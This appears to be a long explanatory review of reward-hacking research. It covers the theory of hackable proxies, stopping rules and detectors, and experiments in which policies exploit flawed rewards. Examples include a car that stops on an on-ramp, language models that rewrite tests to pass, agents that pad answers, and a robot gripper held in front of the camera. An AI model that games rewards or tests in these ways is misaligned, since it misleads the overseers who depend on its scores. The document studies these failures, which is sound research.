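Finite sets of policies are an exception. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as each policy is a fixed choice of which rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms. But if the robot can also choose at random, the first proxy becomes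 hackable too. Cleaning only the attic, on nine days out of ten, earns an average of 0.9 a day under both rewards, while cleaning only the kitchen every day earns 1 under the true reward and 0 under the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues proved that every finite set of policies allows some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding the condition that the policies' occupancy measures do not all lie on one line. The theorem guarantees only that such a proxy exists, so the proxy a designer has written may still be hackable. The 2026 paper also extends the analysis to agents that plan with an imperfect model of their environment. When the set of policies is large, the model will almost always rank some pair of policies in the wrong order, and even a finite set brings no general guarantee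 for these agents.

The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts disagreements of any size, including ones that would never come up in training. For example, a policy that solved climate change would count against a dishwashing reward, even though a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to find such a policy by accident. Other researchers therefore use looser definitions, such as the correlation-based one in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). Skalse and colleagues' theorem rules out a blanket guarantee for nearly all proxies, but it does not predict how often training will do harm, or how much. They advise using learned rewards for training in a controlled setting and validating the resulting policy before deploying it.

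### Proxies that leave something out

Theory supports a stronger conclusion when the proxy omits part of the goal and the agent has limited resources. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model the world as a set of attributes that people value, with a constraint on how high they can all be at once. The proxy depends on only some of these attributes. If optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its lowest possible value in that state, because otherwise the agent could lower one further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

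Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The true value is the sum of all four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and quality. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system starts with low revenue and high well-being.

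| | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, revenue is low and an extra unit uses up little of the constraint. The exchange is worthwhile until all four attributes reach 5. After that, each extra unit of revenue or quality takes away more than one unit of diversity or well-being. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the value gained per unit of resource an attribute's sensitivity. The true value rises as long as the agent moves resources from less sensitive attributes to more sensitive ones, and falls when it does the reverse.

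The loss in this example is limited because the omitted attributes cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the true value will fall below any given level if two conditions hold. A large enough change to the world in any direction must be impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The first condition holds, for instance, when every attribute has diminishing returns that tend to zero, and total value and total cost are each sums over the attributes. The theorem covers every optimisation algorithm that eventually maximises the proxy. For many robots the damage is limited. For example, an arm whose reward ignores scratches can at worst ruin every part it handles.

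Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examined remedies. If the agent can hold all the omitted attributes constant, the conflict disappears, but a designer who left an attribute out may not know that it needs protecting. Another remedy is to revise the proxy regularly, each time choosing the attributes that are most sensitive in the current state. Each revision improves the outcome, provided that the agent doesn't waste resources or change the world too much between revisions. If the agent might waste resources, only switching it off immediately guarantees no loss.

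Adding something to the goal can be as harmful as leaving something out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a simple example in which the reward slightly confuses what people want with the steps they think will lead to it. Optimising that reward produces poor results on the true one. The hovering arm's reward has the same fault, because it treats closeness to the hole as valuable in itself.

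In the model of *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. But if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, any amount of information, however small, is enough for some proxy to lead to better results than today's. The paper calls this Goldilocks' law.

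### The geometry of a rise and fall

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the true return often rises before it falls. They treat each policy's occupancy measure as a point in space. In an environment with finitely many states and actions, the points for all policies fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces and straight edges. Its corners are deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. Return is linear in the occupancy measure, so each reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and the best policy is the one whose point lies furthest in that direction.

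Karwowski and colleagues assume that training roughly follows the path of steepest ascent, on which the proxy rises fastest for a given change in behaviour. Inside the solid, this path runs straight in the proxy's direction, and if the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, both returns must rise. When the path hits a face, it turns and follows the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true return.

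A triangle with corners O at (0, 0), P at (1, 0.2) and Q at (0.6, 1) is enough to show this. The true return is x. In the peg example, x could measure how often the arm seats the peg and y how long it hovers near the hole, each on a suitable scale. Training starts at O.

Suppose the proxy is x + 0.6y. The path runs from O in the direction (1, 0.6) and reaches the edge PQ near (0.85, 0.51). By then the proxy has risen to 1.15 and the true return to 0.85. The path then turns towards Q, because the proxy is 1.20 there and only 1.12 at P. On this last stretch the proxy gains 0.05, or about 4 per cent, while the true return falls from 0.85 to 0.6, or about 29 per cent.

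With the proxy x + 0.4y, the path reaches the same edge near (0.92, 0.37). The proxy is now higher at P (1.08) than at Q (1.00), so the path turns towards P, and the true return rises from 0.92 to its maximum of 1.

| Proxy | Angle to the true reward | True return on reaching the edge | Final true return |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + 0.4y | 22° | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| x + 0.6y | 31° | 0.85 | 0.60 |

The switch comes at a weight of 0.5. Moving along the edge from P to Q changes x by −0.4 and y by 0.8, so the proxy x + wy changes by −0.4 + 0.8w, which is positive only when w is above 0.5. A weight of 0.49 therefore leads to the best policy and a weight of 0.51 to one that is 40 per cent worse, although early training looks almost the same. Both final policies are better than the one at O, but the policy trained with a weight of 0.51 is much worse than the best checkpoint along the way.

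Real environments have far more than two dimensions, and a path of steepest ascent may hit many faces. At each turn, the proxy rises more slowly for a given change in behaviour, because the path has already followed the faster directions as far as it can. A slower rise in the proxy leaves more room for the true return to fall. According to Karwowski and colleagues, this is why a drop in true return becomes more likely under stronger optimisation pressure and less likely when the angle between the rewards is small.

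### How often it happened in small environments

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in four kinds of artificial environment: grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff that the agent could slip over, environments with random transitions among up to 512 states, and branching trees. For each environment they drew two reward functions at random, took one as the true reward, and mixed in increasing proportions of the other to make ten proxies at different angles to the true reward. They then calculated policies for each proxy at increasing levels of optimisation pressure, using value iteration, a standard method for finding the best policy when the environment's workings are known.

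Before comparing results, they scaled each reward so that the worst policy returned 0 and the best returned 1. They measured damage as the highest true return at any level of pressure minus the true return at full pressure. In the triangle with the proxy x + 0.6y, the damage would be 0.25. The true return dropped in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 data points.

Drops occurred in ordinary small grids with rewards drawn at random, which is evidence that they don't require a software bug or a bizarre environment. But the percentage doesn't estimate how often they occur in real projects. It depends on how the researchers chose the environments and mixed the rewards, and it counts every drop, however small. Engineers, who don't draw their rewards at random, may choose proxies at smaller angles to the goal, which would make drops rarer, or they may miss a loophole that random rewards seldom contain. The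 experiment also used value iteration, which avoids the errors that neural networks make in unfamiliar states, so it leaves out a common source of failure.

### Stopping before the turn

Because the proxy's rise slows at each turn, a designer can use the slowdown as a warning. Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule that requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If πᵢ and πᵢ₊₁ are successive policies with occupancy measures ηᵢ and ηᵢ₊₁, J is the proxy return and ‖R‖ is the length of the proxy's reward vector, training should stop at πᵢ as soon as

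[J(πᵢ₊₁) − J(πᵢ)] / ‖ηᵢ₊₁ − ηᵢ‖ < sin(θ) × ‖R‖

The left side is the gain in the proxy per unit of change in behaviour. The length on the right counts only the part of the reward along directions in which policies can differ. When the gain falls below the threshold, at least one reward within the angle θ of the proxy would decrease if training continued, and that could be the true reward.

In the triangle with the proxy x + 0.6y, the proxy rises by 1.17 per unit of distance on the way to the edge and by 0.09 along it. The threshold for an angle of 31 degrees is 0.6, so the rule stops training at the edge and keeps the true return of 0.85. With the proxy x + 0.4y and an angle of 22 degrees, the threshold is 0.4 and the gain along the edge is again 0.09. The rule stops there too, at a true return of 0.92, although continuing to P would have raised it to 1. The rule cannot distinguish the two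 cases because it uses only the proxy and the angle.

In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented the drop in every case. It also lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment, and it lost less when the angle was small. They recommend it mainly where avoiding a drop matters more than achieving the best result.

The guarantee also depends on θ. If the designer sets it too high, training stops earlier than necessary but remains safe. If it is too low, the policy can end up as bad as it would be without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with an expensive but trustworthy measure of the true reward, such as expert judgement. In CoastRunners, an estimate based on ordinary races would probably have been too low because it would have missed the lagoon. The rule also requires occupancy measures,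 which engineers can only approximate from trial episodes when the task is large. These estimates can be noisy and take a lot of computation.

### When a reward model has a low error

Designers usually check a reward model by its average error on examples that were not used for training. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently low error guarantees low regret, meaning that the policy which maximises the learned reward loses little true return compared with the best policy. But no fixed level of error, however small, is enough for every realistic set of training data. For some, the regret can still be high.

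Both results can hold because the error is an average over the training data, and the optimised policy may behave in ways that are rare in those data. Suppose a robot can either grasp a part normally, for a true reward of 0.8, or jam its gripper against the fixture, for a true reward of 0. Jamming accounts for one in 1,000 of the recorded examples. The reward model scores normal grasps perfectly but gives jamming 0.9, perhaps because the part looks firmly held. Its average error is only 0.0009 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet a policy that maximises the learned reward will jam the gripper every time and earn no true reward.

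An average error below 0.0008 would have ruled this out, because the model's errors on the two actions would have had to total at least 0.8 to put them in the wrong order. If jamming had appeared in only one in 100,000 examples, the average error would have had to be below 0.000008. How low the error must be therefore depends on how well the data cover the worst behaviour an optimiser might find. Fluri and colleagues found similar problems when a penalty keeps the policy near a base policy.

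*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for models trained on people's preferences. It treats the learned reward as a mixture of an output's true acceptability and a spurious component. In its example with two possible outputs, the reward appears predictive during training, but optimising it lowers the share of outputs that people would accept.

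A more demanding check is to train a new policy from scratch on the finished reward model. A policy trained alongside the reward model helps produce the data the model learns from, so the model may be accurate only around that policy's behaviour. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues ran this check in small environments and continuous control tasks, and found that learned rewards could fail when reused this way.

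## What do experiments show when the true score is recorded alongside the proxy?

Theory doesn't establish how often or how far the true score falls in realistic tasks, and most training runs can't show this because nobody records the true score along the way. Researchers therefore look for tasks in which a computer can calculate both the proxy and the true score with little computation. They train only on the proxy and plot the two scores side by side.

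### Nine proxies in four simulated tasks

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports both the proxy and the true score for four simulated tasks. In the traffic task, the policy sets the acceleration of a few autonomous cars among simulated human drivers. In the epidemic task, it tightens, loosens or keeps a city's social-distancing rules each day, using test results without access to the true number of infections. In the glucose task, it gives insulin every five minutes to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The fourth is Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river and shoots enemies.

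For these tasks they wrote nine faulty proxies of three kinds. A misweighted proxy includes the right terms but gives them the wrong weights, such as too small a penalty for acceleration, which stands for carbon emissions. An ontological error expresses the same aim through a different quantity, such as average speed instead of commute time. An error of scope measures over too small an area. For example, a city that monitored speed only on its highways might push congestion onto local streets.

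They then trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy. The largest had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the task.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Kind | Did the true reward fall in larger networks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes, suddenly |
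| Traffic | Uses average speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic | Penalises harm to health too little | Misweighting | No |
| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No |
| Riverraid | Penalises shooting | Ontological | No |
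| Glucose | Uses health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes, but not suddenly |

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In four of these cases it dropped sharply at a particular network size, where the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition. Extrapolating the trend from smaller networks would not have predicted the drop.

The true score fell with three of the four proxies that had ontological errors and one of the four that had misweightings. These numbers are too small to show which kind of error is more likely to lower the true score. The overall rate of five in nine is also not an estimate of how often proxies fail in practice, because the researchers wrote all nine to be wrong.

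### The car that stops on the ramp

In the clearest case, the proxy is average traffic speed, and an autonomous car has to join a busy highway from an on-ramp. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp and leave it there.

An example shows why this scores well. Suppose 20 cars are driving along a kilometre of highway and one car is waiting to merge. If it merges, the others slow from 25 to 22 metres per second.

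| | The car merges | The car stops |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 20 highway cars | 22 m/s | 25 m/s |
| Speed of the ramp car | 15 m/s | 0 m/s |
| Average speed | 21.7 m/s | 23.8 m/s |
| Average journey time | 46 seconds | 67 seconds after ten minutes, and rising |

Stopping the ramp car takes 15 metres per second off the sum of speeds, but each of the 20 highway cars goes 3 metres per second faster, which adds 60. The average speed therefore rises. Journey times can still get worse overall, because the stopped car's journey gets longer for as long as it waits, while the most it can take off the sum of speeds is its own speed.

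A short wait would improve both measures. In this example, the average journey would take less time than with an immediate merge if the ramp car finished its journey within about three minutes. Average speed is a reasonable guide for brief delays and fails only when a policy makes the car wait so long that human drivers would not tolerate it.

The larger networks in the epidemic task also learned to impose restrictions earlier, a strategy the smaller ones had missed. This kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward fell because it included a political penalty for restricting people before they could see signs of an outbreak. Some evaluators might prefer the larger networks' policy, so this result depends heavily on how the researchers defined the true reward.

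In Riverraid, by contrast, a penalty for shooting did no harm. The proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while firing as little as possible, and the true metric was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and earned points by passing checkpoints, so both scores improved. A few agents did find a bug that halted the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

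### More training, finer control, better information

Pan and colleagues also varied three other aspects of an agent's capability, each in one task. The first was training length. With the Riverraid proxy that undervalued smooth movement, both rewards rose at first, but the true reward fell later in training. The same proxy had caused no fall when they varied network size, so counting this result would raise the total to six of the nine proxies.

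In the traffic task, researchers varied how coarsely they rounded the agent's chosen acceleration. Finer control lowered the true reward while the proxy stayed roughly level. In the epidemic task, they increased the rate of random testing, which gave the agent better information about infections. The true reward tended to fall slightly, again without a clear change in the proxy. Neither change would have looked harmful to someone watching the proxy, and an engineer would normally consider both upgrades.

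### Why a positive correlation did not prevent harm

A natural check is to run the current policy for several episodes and see whether those with high proxy scores also have high true scores. Pan and colleagues did this over 30 episodes, using one checkpoint from the first 1 per cent of training and another with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower at the later checkpoint but usually still high. In the examples they examined from the four environments, only the on-ramp proxy had a negative correlation.

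Proxy and true reward can move together within each policy's episodes even when the proxy ranks the policies in the wrong order. Suppose that two traffic policies each have one episode with light traffic and one with heavy traffic:

| | Proxy, light traffic | True, light traffic | Proxy, heavy traffic | True, heavy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Policy B | 12 | 5 | 8 | 1 |

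Under either policy, light traffic raises both the proxy and the true score by 4 points, so the two are perfectly correlated. But moving from policy A to policy B raises the proxy by 2 points and lowers the true score by 3. The correlation check doesn't detect this because it compares only episodes of the same policy, while training chooses between policies.

The correlation still gave some indication of reward hacking. In the examples they plotted, the most highly correlated pairs showed none, and the negatively correlated pair showed the most.

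### Trying to detect the bad policies

Pan and colleagues next asked whether a detector could identify bad policies without access to the true reward. They gave each detector a trusted policy, which people had checked and found acceptable but not outstanding. The detector runs the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compares the two policies' action probabilities in the same state. It turns the differences into a single suspicion score, using either their average or their range over the episode.

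The table shows how often a detector gave a randomly chosen bad policy a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would do this 50 per cent of the time. Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger are standard measures of the distance between probability distributions.

| Proxy | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, misweighted | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
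| Merge, speed measured too narrowly | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, speed instead of commute time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, misweighted | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic, political cost ignored | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task. Both averages did little better than guessing on the stopped car, the most obvious failure to a human observer. The range did much better there and in the epidemic task, perhaps because the policies differed sharply at a few moments and averaging diluted those differences. But the range was the worst of the three on the other tasks, and a user who doesn't know how a policy will fail can't tell which detector would suit that failure.

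The percentages are also rough. Each task had only 10 to 23 policies, and one of the researchers labelled them as acceptable or problematic, leaving out ambiguous cases. The epidemic task had six bad policies and seven good ones, which makes 42 possible pairs, so getting one more pair right raises a detector's score by more than two points.

### Health or cost?

In the glucose task, Pan and colleagues used a medical measure of risk as the proxy and the expected cost of treatment as the true reward, with a patient in mind who can't afford the safest treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar more than smaller ones did, but they used more insulin. At $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit saves money only if it takes fewer than about 4,200 extra units. The larger network's treatment cost more overall, so it counted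 as a failure even though the patient was at lower risk.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used the same simulator but reversed the roles, so that the true reward measured the patient's health and the proxy prioritised reducing the cost of insulin. A policy that fails in the first study because it spends more to keep the patient healthy could therefore succeed in the second. The text of the earlier paper treats cost as the true reward, but its summary table lists minimising health risk as the objective.

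Laidlaw and colleagues also compared each trained policy with a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. They count a result as reward hacking only if proxy and true reward were positively correlated under the base policy and the trained policy's true reward is lower than the base policy's. They mainly wanted to test penalties for moving too far from the base policy, but they also trained on each proxy without a penalty. The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, so a negative number closer to zero is an improvement.

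| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

In the last task, the agent can stand in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered. In every task, training on the proxy led to a lower true reward than the base policy earned. Training on the true reward beat the base policy each time, which shows that the tasks were learnable and that the proxy caused the drop.

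The traffic result also qualifies the negative correlation in the earlier study. Laidlaw and colleagues found that, under the model of human driving, higher average speeds went with shorter commutes. The two studies calculated the correlation slightly differently, but speed is a sensible proxy for commute time when cars are driven as people drive them, and the policy that stops on the ramp drives very differently.

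### Measuring the rise and fall in language models

Human judgements of a language model's answers are too slow to collect for a plot of the true score alongside the proxy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI therefore used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This model scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was labelled as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

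The researchers optimised the language model using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers to a question and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They used KL divergence, measured in nats, to track how far each method moved the model from its starting point. A policy has moved about 10 nats if it gives only answers from a set that the original model would hit once in 22,000 attempts, with their relative frequencies unchanged. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 1,000 answers gives 5.9 nats and choosing from 60,000 gives 10.

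With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α describes the initial gain and β describes how quickly it erodes. Their values depend on the method and the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks when log d = α/β − 1 and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

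Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.4 for reinforcement learning. The gold score is then 1.4 above its starting level at 4 nats, peaks at 1.8 above it at 20 nats, and drops to 0.8 above it at 100 nats. Proxy scores grew roughly in proportion to d at larger distances, so between 20 and 100 nats the proxy score would more than double while the gold score's gain fell by more than half.

Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when they tested it up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula, however, can't be right for very small values of d, because its slope is infinite at d = 0. The fall in the gold score rules out the simplest regressional model, in which errors are independent and normally distributed, because under that model the score would have kept rising.

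Larger reward models and more training data produced better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less than the traffic experiment would suggest. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with a similar gap between proxy and gold. The two results are compatible because the traffic networks varied far more in size. The smallest may have been unable to learn to exploit the proxy, whereas both language models had already learned a great deal before this training began.

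The gold score is also a model's output. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses any difference between the labels and what people intend, and that it gives only a lower bound on the damage. A proxy and a gold model built in the same way may make the same mistakes, so an answer that exploits a shared mistake will score well on both. Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward for a chatbot. In their other tasks they trained a policy on the true reward for comparison, but they didn't do this for the chatbot because they found that enough optimisation could exploit the large model too.

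On tasks such as summarisation, OpenAI typically reached about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall. That figure is for 2022 models, and OpenAI expected better reward models and training methods to raise it.

### When the judges disagree

Some newer language models train on a rubric, a list of criteria that another model marks as met or not met. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) adapts the gold-model design to such training. Every 20 steps, the researchers grade the policy's answers to unfamiliar questions twice, once with the judge used in training and once with a stronger judge from a different model family. They also count how often the training judge marks a criterion as met when the stronger judge marks it as not met. Like the earlier gold model, the stronger judge is only the best available estimate of quality, as *Rubric Dropout* acknowledges.

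A better judge doesn't help if the rubric is incomplete. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers trained a model on medical questions with a strong judge and compared it with the original model. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they judged with the rubric. When judges of the same class compared overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4 per cent. The trained model met more of the listed criteria but got worse at things the rubric left out, such as factual precision, relevance and conciseness.

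Qualities that the rubric scores can also decline. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, split rubric scores into their component dimensions and found that some consistently fell as the total rose. Training favoured the dimensions that the rubric covered most heavily. Unlike the omitted attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content recommender, the neglected dimensions were scored, so plotting each one separately reveals the decline.

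### Runs that fell and runs that stalled

Tasks with checkable answers don't need a judge. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave language models a set of numbers and asked for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target. The model writes its answer in one file, and the test is in another. It can edit both files, so it can earn the proxy reward by solving the problem, changing the target, or rewriting the test so that everything passes. The researchers also recorded whether the expression solved the original problem, but did not use this in training.

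Of eight ready-made models, only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the real task, even though the loophole was always open to them. The researchers then added a stage before reinforcement learning, in which they trained models on worked solutions from a stronger model, o4-mini. They kept only the solutions that passed the test, but the test was the proxy, so about 1.2 per cent of the remaining examples were cheats. After this training, several models that had not cheated before learned to do so within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two of them reached cheating rates above 96 per cent in the final evaluation. In some models, the true score levelled off before the cheating took over. Others stopped producing correct solutions that they had been able to produce before.

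If the true score has fallen, an earlier checkpoint is better than the current one, and the team can go back to it. If the score has only stalled, there may be no better checkpoint, and the team needs a different reward, an easier task or a more capable model.

Two other accounts include examples of both. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a search agent that looks up answers to factual questions and a coding agent that repairs bugs in real software. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for sounding like a lawyer.

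| Run | Proxy | True metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search agent (Verma) | Rose to about 0.50 | Exact answers went from 26.8% to 19.9% | Fell |
| Coding agent (Verma) | 0.196 at step 16, 0.181 at step 146 | About 5% of attempts passed any test, with no gain in bugs solved | Stalled |
| Legal model (Sahoo and Shenk), by accuracy | Rose from about −0.5 to +1.7 | 50.0% to 7.2% | Fell |
| Legal model, by signed score | The same | Stayed near zero | Stalled |

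The search agent's reward was a weighted sum that included points for a correct answer and for using the retrieved text, minus penalties for excessive, repeated or badly formed searches. The agent could earn the points for good search behaviour even when its answer was wrong, and they were easier to get than the points for a correct answer. Training later collapsed. Verma suspected that the limit on answer length was the cause and doubled it, but training collapsed again.

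The drop of 6.9 points needs some caution, because a change in how the team evaluated the agent could produce a gap that large. Elsewhere in the project, two evaluations of another version of the agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8 and 23.1 per cent, and Verma had not resolved the difference.

Verma first rewarded the coding agent only when the software's tests passed. The 14-billion-parameter model almost never succeeded, and its outputs shrank to about four tokens, or fragments of text. Adding rewards for activity, such as running commands, producing output and changing code, helped keep later runs stable. Verma concludes that these rewards taught the agent to look busy instead of repairing bugs. But the average reward didn't rise either, so this run doesn't show a proxy improving while the task gets worse. The model may simply have been too weak to learn from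 about 280 difficult problems.

The legal model appears twice in the table because the result depends on how the evaluator scores a missing answer. Sahoo and Shenk rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, but did not reward correct answers. During training, they also recorded a true reward of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no usable answer. On their 320 test questions, the original model was right on 50 per cent and wrong on 40 per cent, for an average of +0.10. The trained model was right on 7.2 per cent and wrong on 3.7 per cent, for an average of about +0.04, so by this measure it looked nearly as good as the original even though it had almost stopped answering.

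A length limit probably caused much of the collapse. The proxy rewarded longer responses up to about 308 words, but the model was limited to 256 tokens per response, which hold fewer than 308 words. Its responses grew until they reached that limit. The model was instructed to put its answer last, so the limit could cut the answer off. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the model also learned to avoid committing itself, and they suggest repeating the test with a higher limit.

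These results also don't show whether training damaged the model's legal reasoning. When the trained model did answer, it was right 65.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.6 per cent before training, but it gave only about 35 answers. On a smaller set of questions, it answered five and got one right. All the results come from a single training run.

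## What happens when robots are trained on learned rewards?

A simulator or a game can compute a true score at any moment, but a real robot often has little more than camera images from which to judge success. Laboratories therefore increasingly train robots on a reward model that scores each attempt from those images. The policy can then earn more reward either by doing the task better or by producing images that only look like success.

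### A hand in front of the camera

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of short clips of the agent. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which covers the same research, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead learned to hold its gripper in the camera's line of sight to the object, which made it look as if the robot had grasped it.

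The human evaluators could not judge depth well from a flat image. Even a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would have rewarded the trick, and more comparisons of the same kind would not have removed it. The researchers fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators estimate depth.

### How a model turns video into a reward

Newer reward models don't need a person to compare clips for every new task. They start from a vision-language model, a network that can answer questions about pictures because it was trained on large amounts of images and text. The reward model takes a few video frames and an instruction such as "open the middle drawer", and outputs a score.

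In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) built their reward model on a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. They inserted a marker after each video frame and added small networks that convert the model's internal state at that marker into a progress score from 0 to 1 and a probability that the robot has completed the task. Both numbers depend only on the current and earlier frames, so the model can score an attempt that is still under way.

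For a successful demonstration with T frames, the training target for progress at frame t is t/T, so the sixth of eight frames counts as 75 per cent complete. This target doesn't suit a failed attempt, in which the robot may get close and then drop the object. Liang and colleagues therefore also trained the model to pick the better of two videos for a given instruction. Some pairs contained a success and a failure. In others, one video came from a different task or ran partly backwards to imitate a robot undoing its work. The training data contained more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot.

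In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained separate models to estimate progress, detect completion and pick which of two frames is closer to the goal. In simulated tasks, each model raised the average success of a policy already trained by imitation, and the progress model helped most.

Laboratories want general reward models because reinforcement learning on real robots otherwise depends on people labelling attempts by hand, or on engineers tuning a hand-written reward through long trial and error (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, *RoboReward*, 2026). Some hand-written rewards, for example, track coloured pixels in part of the camera image to detect whether an object is in place (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, 2026). Engineers have to rewrite such a rule for each task, whereas a general reward model needs only a new instruction.

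### High reward and almost no success

In *What Matters to You?*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated arm to push two objects together into a goal region. One of their reward models learned to predict a score directly from images, using a simulated human's 150 rankings of videos. After 350 rounds of training, the policy scored highly on this model, but its true success rate was still near zero. The same learning algorithm reached about 70 per cent success with the true reward, so the task was learnable and the learned reward caused the failure.

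Heat maps showed that the reward network responded strongly to the robot arm and the background, neither of which determined success. Doubling the number of rankings helped only slightly. Tian and colleagues' own method used the same 150 rankings to adjust which image features the network represents, then rewarded the robot for matching expert videos. This method performed about as well as the true reward.

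Gumbsch and colleagues found the same pattern with a much larger model. They used a pretrained vision-language model, without further training, to detect whether a simulated arm had fitted a nut onto a peg. Over five training runs, the predicted reward rose, but the policy never completed the task. The model tended to predict success too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the nut.

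On another task, placing a can, they measured these errors on clips cut from successful demonstrations. The model classified every completed placement as a success, but it also classified 26.1 per cent of the clips that ended before completion as successes. If it made errors at the same rate on a policy that succeeds in 5 per cent of its attempts, then in 1,000 attempts it would reward all 50 successes and about 248 of the 950 failures. About five out of six rewards would therefore go to failures.

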